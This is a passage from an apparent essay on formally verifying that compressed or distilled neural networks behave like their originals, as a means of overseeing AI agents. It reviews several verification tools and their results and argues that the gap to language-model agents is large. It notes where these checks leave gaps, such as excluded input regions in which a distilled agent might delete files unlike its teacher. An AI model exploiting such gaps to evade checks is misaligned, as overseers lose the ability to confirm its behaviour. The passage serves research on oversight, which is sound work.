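This stays small when compression has changed the weights only slightly.

In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) built VeryDiff, a tool that does this with more precise bounds than intervals. They first tested it on small networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions, each with five inputs and 250 hidden neurons, comparing them with versions in which other researchers had pruned 5–30% of the neurons. With a limit of two minutes per case, VeryDiff proved equivalence in 150 of 306 cases and found a counterexample in 153. For a pruned network that reads handwritten digits, it proved equivalence in 352 of 701 cases, but in only 23 without the differential bounds.

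VeryDiff had more trouble with larger networks. On four other pruned digit networks, with up to three layers of 1,024 neurons, it settled only about a quarter of 3,200 questions in the time allowed. Tracking the difference also helped less in networks with four hidden layers than in networks with two. A verifier that reads the weights of both networks doesn't have to query the specification one input at a time, which answers part of Shah's objection. But these results are a bad sign for Christiano's chain of proofs, because an overseer that consults M a hundred times, with some replies feeding into later questions, is in effect an extremely deep network, and loose bounds accumulate with depth.

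Outputs that differ by less than ε can still lead to different decisions if two options have nearly equal scores. Teuber and colleagues therefore also tried to prove that the copy chooses the same label whenever the original's confidence is at least δ. They tested 1,600 such claims about 40 pruned networks for classifying particles at CERN, the physics laboratory. VeryDiff found counterexamples to 1,427 and proved 77. Some of the pruned networks had lost about half their accuracy, so many of the disagreements are unsurprising. In one of the better cases, VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove that a network with two layers of 20 neurons agreed with the original whenever the original was at least 90% confident. Other proofs held only at 99.99999% confidence, which may exclude nearly every input of interest.

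Proofs can also fail for reasons outside the mathematics. Current equivalence verifiers don't fully account for the rounding computers do when they run a network, so Teuber and colleagues left out quantized networks, for which others have built a separate tool. In 13 cases, Marabou, a well-known verifier, returned a false counterexample where all the other tools had proved equivalence, possibly because of a bug.

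### Certificates for most of a region

A single disagreement defeats an equivalence proof, even if it affects a tiny part of the region. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, ask for less. Their certificate states that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of the region, measured by volume. The method first calculates upper and lower bounds on the difference, then uses Bernstein's inequality to limit how often a bound can stray far from its average:

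P(Z − E[Z] ≥ *t*) ≤ exp(−*t*² / (2σ² + 2M*t*/3))

Here Z is the bound's value on a random input, σ² is the variance of Z, and M is the furthest Z can be from its average. Compression usually changes outputs by similar small amounts across a region, so σ² is small and the limit is tighter than one that ignores the variance.

The largest network had five layers of 2,048 neurons and classified small colour photographs. Within the region, 30 pixels of a photograph could vary up to a limit. After 5% pruning, giving up 0.01% of the region allowed that limit to be 20% larger than in a worst-case proof. Li and colleagues don't report running times.

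For safety, the excluded 0.01% matters more than the 20%. If an agent handles ten million requests a day, spread evenly over the region, about 1,000 of them will be requests on which it might depart from the original, and student B's file deletion could easily be among these. Random sampling provides nearly the same information as the certificate. By the rule of three, 30,000 random inputs without a disagreement support the same 99.99% figure with 95% confidence, and a network this small can process them quickly. The certificate removes the risk of a lucky sample, but its guarantee can be much weaker than necessary. In the paper's example with one input, it guarantees agreement on only 24% of the region, while a direct calculation from the same bounds gives at least 78%.

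### Students that are easier to verify

Developers can also choose the student to make verification easier. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) did this with DAVE-2, a network of 82,669 neurons that steers a car from camera images. The paper defined ten properties, each requiring that small changes to one test image leave the steering angle within 10 degrees of the correct one. A verifier ran for an average of 5.6 hours per property and returned "unknown" for all ten.

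The researchers then removed two layers and distilled the original into the smaller design. The student had 81,405 neurons, only 1.5% fewer than the original, but the same verifier proved all ten properties in just under three hours each. The student's steering stayed close to the original's, with a mean squared difference of 0.003. A student with 11 neurons took seconds to verify, but its steering differed from the original's by 0.062 on the same measure.

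Proving a property of the student directly may be enough for a distilled agent, since the student is the model that developers release. The proof doesn't show that the student agrees with its teacher, or that the teacher is safe. But it does rule out the student inheriting a flaw that violates the property, which a proof of equivalence to the teacher doesn't.

Training can make a network easier to verify without changing its design. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds are often loose for ordinary networks but can become tight if they are part of the training objective. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) adds distillation to this kind of training. The student learns to match the internal features of a teacher already trained to resist attacks, while keeping its own bounds tight.

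| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 88.2% | 81.6% |
| Still correct under a strong set of attacks | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Proved correct for every small change | 1.2% | 64.4% |

The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and a "small change" alters each pixel by at most 2/255 of the brightness range. The last row covers only the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes of verification for each. The attacks failed on most of the teacher's images, but the verifier could prove almost nothing about them.

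Most of the student's advantage comes from the training with bounds, since the same training reached 63.5% on the full test set without a teacher and 64.4% with one. The teacher improved ordinary accuracy more, from 79.8% to 81.6%. The teacher and student had the same design, so the distillation did not compress the model.

These results support Christiano's hope that developers could train models to make verification easier, but they also show a loss of accuracy. When the permitted change was four times as large, the student classified only 55% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 78% for the teacher. Resisting every permitted change to an image may be harder than avoiding catastrophes, which Christiano hoped a model could do with some margin. But nobody has defined avoiding catastrophes precisely enough to compare the two.

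### The distance to language-model agents

| Work | What the proof guarantees | Largest network | Input region | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuber and colleagues | Outputs within ε of the original's, or the same label when the original is confident | Three layers of 1,024 neurons; for labels at a chosen confidence, two layers of 80 | Small changes to an image, or 15–24 pixels that can take any value; for particles, ranges of 0.1–3 standard deviations | Limit of 2 minutes per question, or 10 for labels at a chosen confidence |
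| Li and colleagues | Outputs within ε of the original's on 99.99% of the region | Five layers of 2,048 neurons | Limited changes to 30 pixels | Not reported |
| Shriver and colleagues | Student's steering within 10 degrees of the correct angle | 81,405 neurons | Small changes to each of ten images | Just under 3 hours per property |
| De Palma | Student's label stays correct | Seven-layer image classifier | Changes of up to 2/255 at each pixel | Up to 10 minutes per image |

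The largest network in *SimCert* has about 23 million weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, about 29,000 times as many. Language models also use the transformer design, in which activations multiply one another. Li and colleagues leave both transformers and distillation to future work.

Regions are also harder to define for text than for images. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a word can't be changed by a small amount. A verifier could work with the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but most points near a given word don't correspond to any text, and a harmless rewording of the sentence may be far away. A useful region for an agent would be something like "every email a customer might send", which nobody can describe as a set of numerical ranges.

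Each token an agent writes and each result it gets from a tool becomes part of its next input. A proof about a task would therefore have to track the bounds through thousands of runs of the network and cover everything the tools might return.

Developers may get further by verifying a small part of the system. A network that approves or blocks a payment based on five numbers would be close in size to the networks that advise pilots. The proof would cover that decision, but not the language model that reads an invoice and supplies the five numbers. Developers could also verify ordinary software around the agent, such as the code that makes sure account numbers come only from the user. In October 2026, Anthropic announced machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which concern this kind of program code, not a network's behaviour.
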